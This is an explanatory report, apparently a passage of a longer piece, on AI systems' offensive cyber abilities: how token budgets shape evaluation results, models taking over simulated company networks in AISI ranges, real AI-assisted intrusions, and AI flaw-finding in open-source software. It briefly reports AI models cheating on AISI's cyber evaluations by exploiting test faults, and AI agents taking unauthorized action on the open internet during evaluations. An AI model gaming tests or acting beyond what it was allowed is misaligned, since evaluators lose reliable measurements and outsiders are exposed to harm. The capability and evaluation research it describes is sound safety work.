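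A limit on tokens keeps tests affordable and comparable, but it can stop a model before it has finished. To study the limit's effect, AISI let each attempt continue until the model found the flag or had used 50 million tokens, and recorded how many tokens each success took. AISI could then score the same attempt at any budget up to 50 million. A success after 8 million tokens, for example, counts as a success at a budget of 10 million and a failure at 5 million. When an attempt became too long for the model to process at once, a summary replaced the earlier part.

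An agent works in steps and rereads much of its earlier work at each one. Evaluators usually count this text every time, so an agent that uses a budget of 50 million tokens writes fewer than 50 million. Rereading takes less computation than reading new text because the computer can store intermediate results for text it has already processed. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of agents on research and programming problems, also counts tokens whose results are stored, and notes that leaving them out would shift a performance curve sideways on a logarithmic scale without changing its shape.

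In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published the first results. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that larger token budgets had rarely helped before, because many models soon stopped making progress. Models released from November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

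The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the pattern continued, another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens, would add another 25 percentage points, bringing the success rate to 55%.

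Even with a limit of 50 million tokens, attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $10 per attempt and a 30% success rate, it would be about $33. On difficult tasks, the cost per success first falls as the token limit rises, because a very low limit allows almost no successes. It later rises because models use more tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong.

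Each attempt uses little compute compared with training. By the 2N rule, processing 50 million tokens with 450 billion active parameters, an outside guess for Claude Opus 4, takes at most about 4.5 × 10^19 FLOP, not counting the extra work that long texts require. A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses as much compute as two million such attempts.

A larger study in June, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), tested ten models on 71 of AISI's tasks, with five attempts per task. The models ranged from OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, to Mythos Preview. At 50 million tokens, all ten were still improving by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in the token budget.

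Larger token budgets help more in some fields than in others. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, raising the limit from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, raising it from 16 million to 30 million also added 0.3 points. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work. In many cyber tasks, the model can try an approach, see whether it works and try something else if it doesn't. The models in AISI's cyber tests also received feedback on whether each flag they submitted was correct.

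### Longer horizons and a steeper trend

Because success rates depend on the token budget, time horizons do too. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the horizon of the best models rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Lyptus found a similar effect with GPT-5.3 Codex.

| Measurement | Token budget | Time horizon | Increase in tokens | Increase in horizon |
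|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, best models, 80% success | 2.5 to 50 million | 2 to 14 hours | 20× | 7× |
| AISI, one recent model, 80% success | 2.5 to 50 million | 40 minutes to 4 hours | 20× | 6× |
| Lyptus, GPT-5.3 Codex, 50% success | 2 to 10 million | 3.1 to 10.5 hours | 5× | 3.4× |

In all three cases, the horizon grew proportionally less than the token budget. It rose roughly as the number of tokens to the power of 0.6 or 0.65 in the first two rows and 0.76 in the Lyptus result, so doubling the budget makes the horizon about 1.5 to 1.7 times as long.

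The 14-hour estimate is the least certain because it is longer than the suite's longest task. AISI had earlier said it could not calculate horizons without the limit of 2.5 million tokens because models succeeded too often. For the later study, it used a penalized fit, a statistical method that discourages extreme estimates when a model solves nearly everything, so the result depends partly on the penalty.

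The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI found the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, it would double every 2.9 months at the larger one, which is growth of about 17-fold a year instead of 5.9-fold.

A larger budget makes the trend steeper only if new models gain more from it than old ones do. In the same example, a leading model from a year earlier would have had a horizon of about 20 minutes at the smaller budget and 50 minutes at the larger one. The extra tokens would have multiplied its horizon by about 2.4, compared with 7 for the newest models. A doubling time measured at a low budget therefore understates how quickly a well-funded user's abilities are growing.

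### Why longer tasks take more tokens

A task that takes a person longer usually takes a model more tokens. AISI examined 78 of its cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and for each it found the smallest number of tokens with which any model had succeeded. It used the cheapest success to reduce the effect of wasted work. In both sets of tasks the relationship was approximately a power law:

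tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^p

The constant c sets the overall number of tokens needed. AISI's fitted exponent p is between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long should need 5 to 10 times as many tokens. The data vary a lot around the trend and leave out tasks that no model solved.

AISI also estimates that a one-minute task takes roughly thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week of work billions. These estimates don't fit the formula well, because a task 60 times as long should take 18 to 60 times as many tokens, not about a thousand times as many. The gap would be smaller if AISI had fitted human time as a function of tokens, since an exponent of 0.7 would then imply about 350 times as many.

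Models also need fewer tokens to complete a task as they improve. Mythos Preview solved tasks that take experts more than eight hours with under 2.5 million tokens, or roughly 300,000 tokens per hour of human work. However, AISI says that no model completed one of its cyber ranges, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a token budget of less than 30 million.

The power law explains why a fixed token budget distorts time horizons. The budget hardly affects short tasks but cuts off long ones, even if the model would have solved them with more tokens. The power law also helps explain why success rises so steadily with the budget, since a suite contains tasks of many lengths and each increase in the budget makes somewhat longer ones possible.

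### Why newer models gain more

McFadyen and colleagues divided the differences between older and newer models into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two of five attempts. Reliability is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs for them. On the cyber tasks, newer models were significantly better in all three. The gains in reach and reliability were largest on the harder tasks.

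A newer model's modest advantage on short tasks can become very large on long ones, because longer attempts give a model more opportunities to make a mistake from which it cannot recover. If an older model had a 10% chance of such a mistake for every million tokens and a newer one had a 1% chance, the older model would succeed 81% of the time on a task that takes 2 million tokens, and the newer one 98%. On a task that takes 20 million tokens, the older model would succeed 12% of the time and the newer one 82%.

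This fits what AISI and Irregular saw. Older models lost track of what they had done, recovered poorly from failures and had trouble planning far ahead, so extra tokens mostly raised the cost. Reinforcement learning probably helped newer models overcome these weaknesses.

One long attempt is sometimes better than many short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget among several attempts worked worst on tasks in which a model gradually changes the state of a computer system. Each new attempt has to repeat the work that led to that state.

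Progress is uneven on individual tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on about 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

Reaching a given level of performance is also becoming cheaper. In July 2026, AISI reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, performed about as well on its narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On tasks that both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, a model of similar ability. These costs are based on the developers' advertised prices.

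### The part played by training compute

AISI, Lyptus and Epoch AI all plot cyber ability against release date, not against the compute used to train each model, so their trends do not isolate the effect of training compute. The trends combine the effects of larger training runs, better algorithms and data, more reinforcement learning, and greater use of test-time compute. A fixed token budget limits the influence of test-time compute but does not separate the other causes.

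The time horizons AISI measured grew 5.9-fold a year, close to the fivefold annual growth in the training compute of the largest language models. This is weak evidence of a connection, since any two quantities that grow exponentially can appear closely related. Horizons have also kept rising since July 2025, even though no publicly known training run has set a new compute record since then.

OpenAI's history suggests that most of the progress up to the end of 2025 came from sources other than pretraining. Its pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. But scores on capture-the-flag tasks rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Better pretraining is unlikely to explain such a large change in three months. Improvements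 in later training and in how the model works through long tasks are more plausible causes.

Pretraining may have mattered more in 2026. OpenAI's Pachocki writes that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged as the company's models reached losses below 0.8. The timing fits, because OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the earlier cyber trends. However, Pachocki gives no cyber scores at different losses, so outsiders can't tell whether ability jumped at 0.8 or rose gradually.

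Better methods or data must also have helped lower the loss, so even if the lower loss caused the improvement, it would not follow that more compute did.

Mythos Preview, which may have taken about 10^27 FLOP to train, is the best candidate for a model that gained cyber ability from being larger. But Epoch AI found that an early version was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version from April was much stronger. If both versions came from the same pretraining run, which is likely but not confirmed, the difference came from later training. That training also uses compute, but Anthropic has not published how much.

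*Cyber-Zero* (2025) further trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the open-weight model Qwen3 on cyber tasks. The further-trained models did better than the originals on three benchmarks at every sampling budget. Both had the same pretraining, so the whole gain came from the additional training.

OpenAI had much less success with its larger open-weight model, gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on cyber tasks brought little improvement. Three further methods, including repeated attempts, each added no more than four percentage points. The model would have needed hundreds of attempts per task to reach 50% on professional-level challenges. OpenAI attributes the small gains to the model's extensive earlier training as an agent, which left less room for improvement. The experiment also shows that a large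 compute budget cannot make up for every weakness in a model.

Another way to separate the causes is to test models without letting them write out their reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) did this for questions in several fields and found that time horizons doubled every 8 to 13 months, depending on the field. This is much slower than the recent cyber trends, which suggests that written reasoning accounts for a considerable part of recent progress, although the tasks differ too much for a precise comparison. General benchmarks also support this, since Epoch AI finds that reasoning models have improved more than twice as fast as others on the ECI.

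Measuring the effect of training compute would require comparing models from one family, trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Whitfill and colleagues did this for general tasks with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. Testing a newer family on cyber tasks, with several token budgets for each model, would show how much a larger training run improves performance and whether the improvement grows with the token budget.

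## What AI systems can do in attacks on whole networks

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, although security experts had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in. Seven months earlier, the best model had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a much weaker network. Neither network had a security team that could notice an attack and stop it. The AI-assisted attacks that the British government reported in 2026 were simpler than the attacks in these tests and exploited familiar weaknesses quickly and cheaply.

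### How errors add up over a long attack

An attacker who wants to control a whole network usually has to break into many computers, and each step depends on the ones before it. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model has a 95% chance of succeeding at each, and a single failure ends the attack. The model would complete the attack about 19% of the time (0.95^32).

This result changes a lot if a model can recover from errors. The table shows how often a model would complete all 32 steps if it could correct none, half or nine-tenths of its failures.

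| Success at each step | No recovery | Recovers from half | Recovers from nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 19% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 44% | 85% |
| 99% | 72% | 85% | 97% |

A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time on its first try can therefore raise its overall success rate from 19% to 85% just by recovering from failed steps. Recovery uses tokens, which is one reason large token budgets help so much in long attacks. These figures are approximate because real steps differ in difficulty and a model may get stuck at the same one every time.

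### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts without login details and needs 32 steps to take over the whole network, using weaknesses that AISI planted. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this range. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

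| Model | Release | Token budget | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100 million | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

With a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, eighteen months of model improvements increased the number of attack steps completed by about eight. Giving Opus 4.6 ten times as many tokens added another six steps and required no special skill from the person running the test. Across the models, the tenfold increase improved results by up to 59%. Progress rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, as on separate tasks, and had not levelled off at 100 million tokens.

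Counting steps overstates how close the models came to finishing the attack. Before Mythos Preview, the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, but AISI estimated that these would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. That averages about 16 minutes for each of those 22 steps and 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten. AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours.

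OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished the range as well, in 2 of 10 attempts, The Decoder reported. That is too close to Mythos Preview's 3 of 10 to show a real difference. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10. If all 32 steps were equally hard and any failure ended the attempt, raising the success rate at each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the completion rate from 30% to 60%.

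AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The most recent models in the February comparison completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps. Mythos Preview failed to finish the range in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version finished in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

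These attacks are cheap to run. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, an attempt using 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus attempt, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro. But V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and extra attempts help little if a model always stops at the same obstacle. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

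GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on separate tasks, but it was further behind on whole attacks. On The Last Ones, it only matched Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the comparison on whole attacks weaker because it has only a few ranges. In July, the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested another open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which trailed the leading American closed models. Even so, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that the ability to attack a weakly defended company network from start to finish is no longer limited to a few closed models.

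Models did less well on a separate set of ranges, published in June as *AgentCyberRange* (2026). They completed a considerable share of realistic attack tasks but were far from reliable over a whole attack. They overlooked possible ways in, their results varied greatly from run to run, and they struggled with the long sequence of steps after the first break-in. OpenAI's Astra models came later, so these results don't show how the best systems of late 2026 would do.

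### Zero Energy

The Last Ones was weakly defended, and AISI expected it to become too easy. It spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defense agency, helped review the range's security. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI planted no route through it and gave each model only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research part of the network.

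AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two succeeded the first time AISI used the range. The times and costs below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
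| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. This doesn't prove that it always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 90% would do the same 28% of the time. It needed about a third of the time that GPT-6 Astra did and two-fifths of the money. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, which is less than AISI allows for an attempt on The Last Ones. An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

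A model can do well on individual attack tasks and still fail to complete a whole attack, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published in September, reports that Sol succeeded in 94% of attempts on individual network attack challenges and GPT-6 Astra in 100%. Yet Sol failed every run of Zero Energy, while Astra completed every one. The small difference in success rates may have compounded over the long attack, or the attack may have depended on one very hard step that only Astra could manage. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Sol might still have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

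Both Astra models worked in a way that AISI had not seen in its ranges before. They formed hypotheses about how the network worked, tested them in experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. A model that can do this depends less on weaknesses that people have already described. But AISI cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so the results don't give a rate of progress. Like those of AISI's other tests, they also don't isolate the effect of training compute.

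In its safety framework, OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI says its findings support OpenAI's earlier judgment that both Astra models reach this level, particularly on the second condition. OpenAI had rated Sol one level lower, at "High".

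### Why the simulated network was easier than a real one

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI then released the model with tighter safeguards and reserved a more permissive version for approved security professionals. The test therefore measured what the model can do without those restrictions rather than what an ordinary customer can get it to do.

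A setup error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers, a step AISI had meant to include in the challenge. The models had no login details, but AISI describes their starting point as "assumed compromise", as if an attacker were already inside. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will separately test starting points outside and inside the network. Until AISI has those results, Zero Energy is good evidence that the models can take control from within a hardened network, but much weaker evidence that they can get into one.

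Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI system watched for attacks and responded. This matters because the risk of discovery adds up over an attack, just as the risk of error does. If each of 32 actions had a 2% chance of alerting a security team that then stopped the attack, the attacker would finish undisturbed 52% of the time. If the attacker needed 64 actions because half of them failed, the figure would fall to 27%. In a range without defenders, a failed attempt uses up only time and tokens, so the models' persistence helps them more there than it would in a well-monitored company.

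Some evidence suggests that AI systems are still weak at avoiding detection. On Irregular's evasion challenges, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 51% for Sol, while results for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%. In March, the NCSC observed that attacks by the models then available tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Models on AgentCyberRange also left warning signs when the network had active defenses. None of these findings shows how GPT-6.2 Astra would perform against a skilled team, but they are reason to doubt that it would repeat its perfect score.

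The simulated company was also unusual in having a small network entirely on its own premises, with no cloud services, real users or accumulated old equipment. A real network would offer an attacker more ways in, but also more to search through. AISI turned off one standard group of Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked security updates issued from September 2026 onward. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on other targets and found that it could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. AISI's and Irregular's findings are compatible if Irregular's targets were better protected, or if the head start in Zero Energy made a large difference.

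In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to check how a model reached its goal, since a model that exploits a fault in the test may lack the skill the test is meant to measure. The setup error in Zero Energy shows how easily such a fault can get into a complicated simulation.

Other limits of the test could make the models look weaker than they are. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a larger token budget or a person guiding the model could improve it. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The arithmetic of recovering from errors suggests that an expert who handled the few steps where a model tends to fail could raise its success considerably.

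### How the National Cyber Security Centre read the result

The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the day AISI published its findings. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, called the result a significant step up. He cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization today, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

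Haigh nevertheless thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly finds. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that Zero Energy was artificial. The test had no defenders, but it is still relevant to the many organizations that lack a team watching their network around the clock. The NCSC has not published an estimate of how many networks are at risk.

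Haigh expects open-weight models to reach abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, because they have recently trailed the best closed models by four to six months. Anyone could then run them without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. Haigh is extrapolating from earlier models, and AISI had warned in July that the past lag does not predict whether open-weight developers will match the largest recent advances. Haigh advises organizations to treat any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

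### Real attacks

Attackers have used AI for much of the work in real intrusions since at least 2025. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully automatic attacks.

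Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state had sponsored the group. Unlike outsiders, it could see how the attackers used Claude, but it published little technical evidence that others could use to check the attribution. The estimate of 80% to 90% is also Anthropic's own. It describes the amount of work, so it doesn't mean that AI could have done the same share of such a campaign's difficult parts without people.

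On November 24, 2026, the UK's NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers had used programs that direct AI agents to search for and exploit weaknesses against organizations in several sectors. Security professionals originally developed these programs to test their own defenses, but attackers combine them with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Some of the attacks breached systems or made services unavailable, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*.

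The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The tools changed the speed, scale, persistence and cost of the attacks. The simulated attacks are much more demanding than these incidents. In Zero Energy, an expensive model worked for hours on one hardened network and developed new methods, while the attackers in these incidents used AI to try familiar methods on many poorly protected systems. An attack that rarely succeeds can still be worthwhile if each attempt costs a few dollars. Processing 100 million tokens with V4-Pro costs $1.19. If each attempt cost that much and one in a thousand succeeded, each success would cost about $1,200.

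The number of attacks is uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* cites the security company Infrawatch, which found such programs on 8,105 internet-connected machines. Some of those machines may belong to professionals testing systems with permission, and one machine can attack many organizations, so the count is better evidence that the programs are widely available than of how many criminal attacks occur.

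ARTEX, the program that has received the most attention, was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission. Engadget also attributes a several-day disruption at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to an AI-powered hack, but gives no source for the role of AI. Even when investigators can identify the program, they can't tell from it who ran it, because many groups use the same programs. The NCSC's warning accordingly refers to "threat actors" in general. The warning is stronger evidence that such attacks have increased than of who carries them out or how much the programs do without human direction.

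AI agents have also taken unauthorized action on the open internet during evaluations, which the NCSC called a serious reminder of the risks AI capabilities pose.

The NCSC's annual report, published on November 3, warned that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. The agency considers China best placed to carry one out, though China has repeatedly denied similar accusations. The NCSC also thinks it highly likely that criminals will use AI-powered ransomware, which locks an organization's data until it pays, against such infrastructure by 2028. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, attributes the danger to old vulnerabilities that attackers can now find and exploit on a far larger scale, more than to new methods of attack.

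## How AI finds and repairs software flaws

AI systems now find flaws in widely used software much faster than people can check and repair them. By November 2, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, according to the company's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the people who maintain the software and knew of 629 repairs. More compute allows more searching and also helps confirm flaws and write repairs. But it does little to speed up the maintainers who decide whether a repair is safe, or the companies that take weeks to install it.

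### Searching for flaws

Before language models, fuzzing was the main automatic method for finding software flaws. A fuzzer runs a program on millions of slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. Each run takes little compute, but random changes rarely produce the unusual inputs needed to reach some parts of a program. A language model can read the code, identify possible flaws and write inputs to test for them.

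The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA, encouraged teams to combine the two methods. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on 53 challenges based on real open-source software. Five teams developed both methods, according to *SoK*, a study of the competition (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). The fuzzers showed the models which parts of a program the tests had not reached. The models' inputs, even unsuccessful ones, gave the fuzzers better starting points.

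According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organizers had planted, or 86%, compared with 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. A single system may have found far fewer. The organizers supplied small test programs that fed inputs to the software. A searcher would otherwise have to write these programs.

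The teams left most of their money unspent. Each had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models, for a total of $945,000 across all teams. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that they spent $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. The budget therefore probably did not limit these systems. Spending averaged about $5,000 for each of the 72 flaws, which includes the cost of repairs and of several teams finding the same flaw.

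Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a previously unknown flaw in the database program SQLite in 2024, and in August 2025 Google announced a first batch of 20 flaws that the agent had found. The numbers rose sharply in 2026. In February, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown, serious flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting.

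In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partner organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. The Firefox figures are the most useful for comparing models because the same organization searched almost the same software, though Mozilla may have put more effort into the second search.

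Irregular ran better-controlled tests of GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on current software and devices, with no planted flaws. Some require the model to find a new flaw, and others to exploit a known one in a realistic setup.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
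| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 15% | 38% |

Sol did no better on easy challenges than on hard ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. Astra discovered several unknown flaws that Sol missed, including one in a widely used database system and one in an up-to-date mobile device. Irregular also found that Astra's successful runs would cost substantially less than Sol's at the same price per token. A developer with a fixed budget could therefore run more searches with Astra, and each would be more likely to succeed.

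### Flaws that do not cause a crash

Many flaws never make a program crash. For example, a program might accept a forged login and keep running normally. Finding such a logic bug requires knowing which rules the program should follow, and programmers often don't write those rules down.

Anthropic tested its models on 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 rediscovered 11 of them by reviewing the source code, and 20 when the researchers also told it the rule that each bug violated. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in working out what the program was supposed to do. Model-assisted fuzzing found none of the bugs without the rule and one with it.

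Newer models did much better at code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the improvement may come from memory of the bugs. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing the code, Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten disclosed through 2024. But there were nine bugs that no model recognized, and of those, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. Memory therefore doesn't explain all of the improvement, although the scores on the full set overstate how well the newest models review unfamiliar code.

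### Why parallel searches work well

Copies of a model can search for flaws independently, with one examining the code that reads images while another examines the login system. Only one search has to succeed. A failed search just wastes tokens, whereas a failed step in an attack on a monitored network can also alert the defenders.

If one search has a probability p of finding a particular flaw, the probability that at least one of n independent searches finds it is

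1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent search has a 2% chance of finding a flaw, a single search will almost certainly miss it, but 100 searches have an 87% chance of finding it. Returns diminish once the easier flaws are gone. If the chance per search is 0.1%, 100 searches have only a 10% chance of success.

Copies of the same model tend to miss the same things, so their searches are not fully independent. OpenAI (2026) published results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. Sol completed 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt had an independent 55.9% chance of success, Sol would have completed 96% within four. Astra, a newer and better model, completed 88.0% in one attempt, more than Sol did in four.

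Varying the method reduces this problem. Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's competition, ran several independent search programs that shared promising inputs. Another finalist gave its language models 23 different search strategies.

More searching also produces more false alarms. If each of 10,000 searches has a 1% chance of producing a convincing but mistaken report, someone has to rule out about 100 such reports. A large search is therefore useful only if checking the results takes little effort.

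### Confirming that a flaw is real

When a model reports a flaw and supplies an input meant to trigger it, a computer can test the report by running the program on that input and checking whether the failure occurs. Deciding how much the flaw matters is harder, because that depends on how people use the software and what an attacker could reach.

In Project Glasswing, six outside security firms do most of the work of reproducing flaws, assessing their severity and writing reports for the maintainers. The table compares Anthropic's latest figures with those from May, which appear in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026).

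| Open-source flaws found by Claude models | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside review, so the number reported includes flaws that are not in the number confirmed. By November, 83% of the candidates had not been reviewed by anyone outside Anthropic's program. Anthropic also says it has not yet had the capacity to report many of the flaws that reviewers have confirmed.

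The reviewers confirmed 94% of the findings they examined, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The firms also prioritize flaws that look serious, so the rate may differ for the rest. The models are better at recognizing a flaw than at judging its severity. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and had confirmed 91% as real but only 62% as that severe.

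The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in June that outsiders could check little of this. His *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem and disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has since published details of many findings as their disclosure periods have ended.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses the public data to argue that the project has largely failed. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The dashboard gives 629, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Garrity also compares the repairs with all 37,966 candidates, which is too harsh because maintainers can't repair flaws that nobody has reported to them. Maintainers had repaired about 12%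 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, by the dashboard's count.

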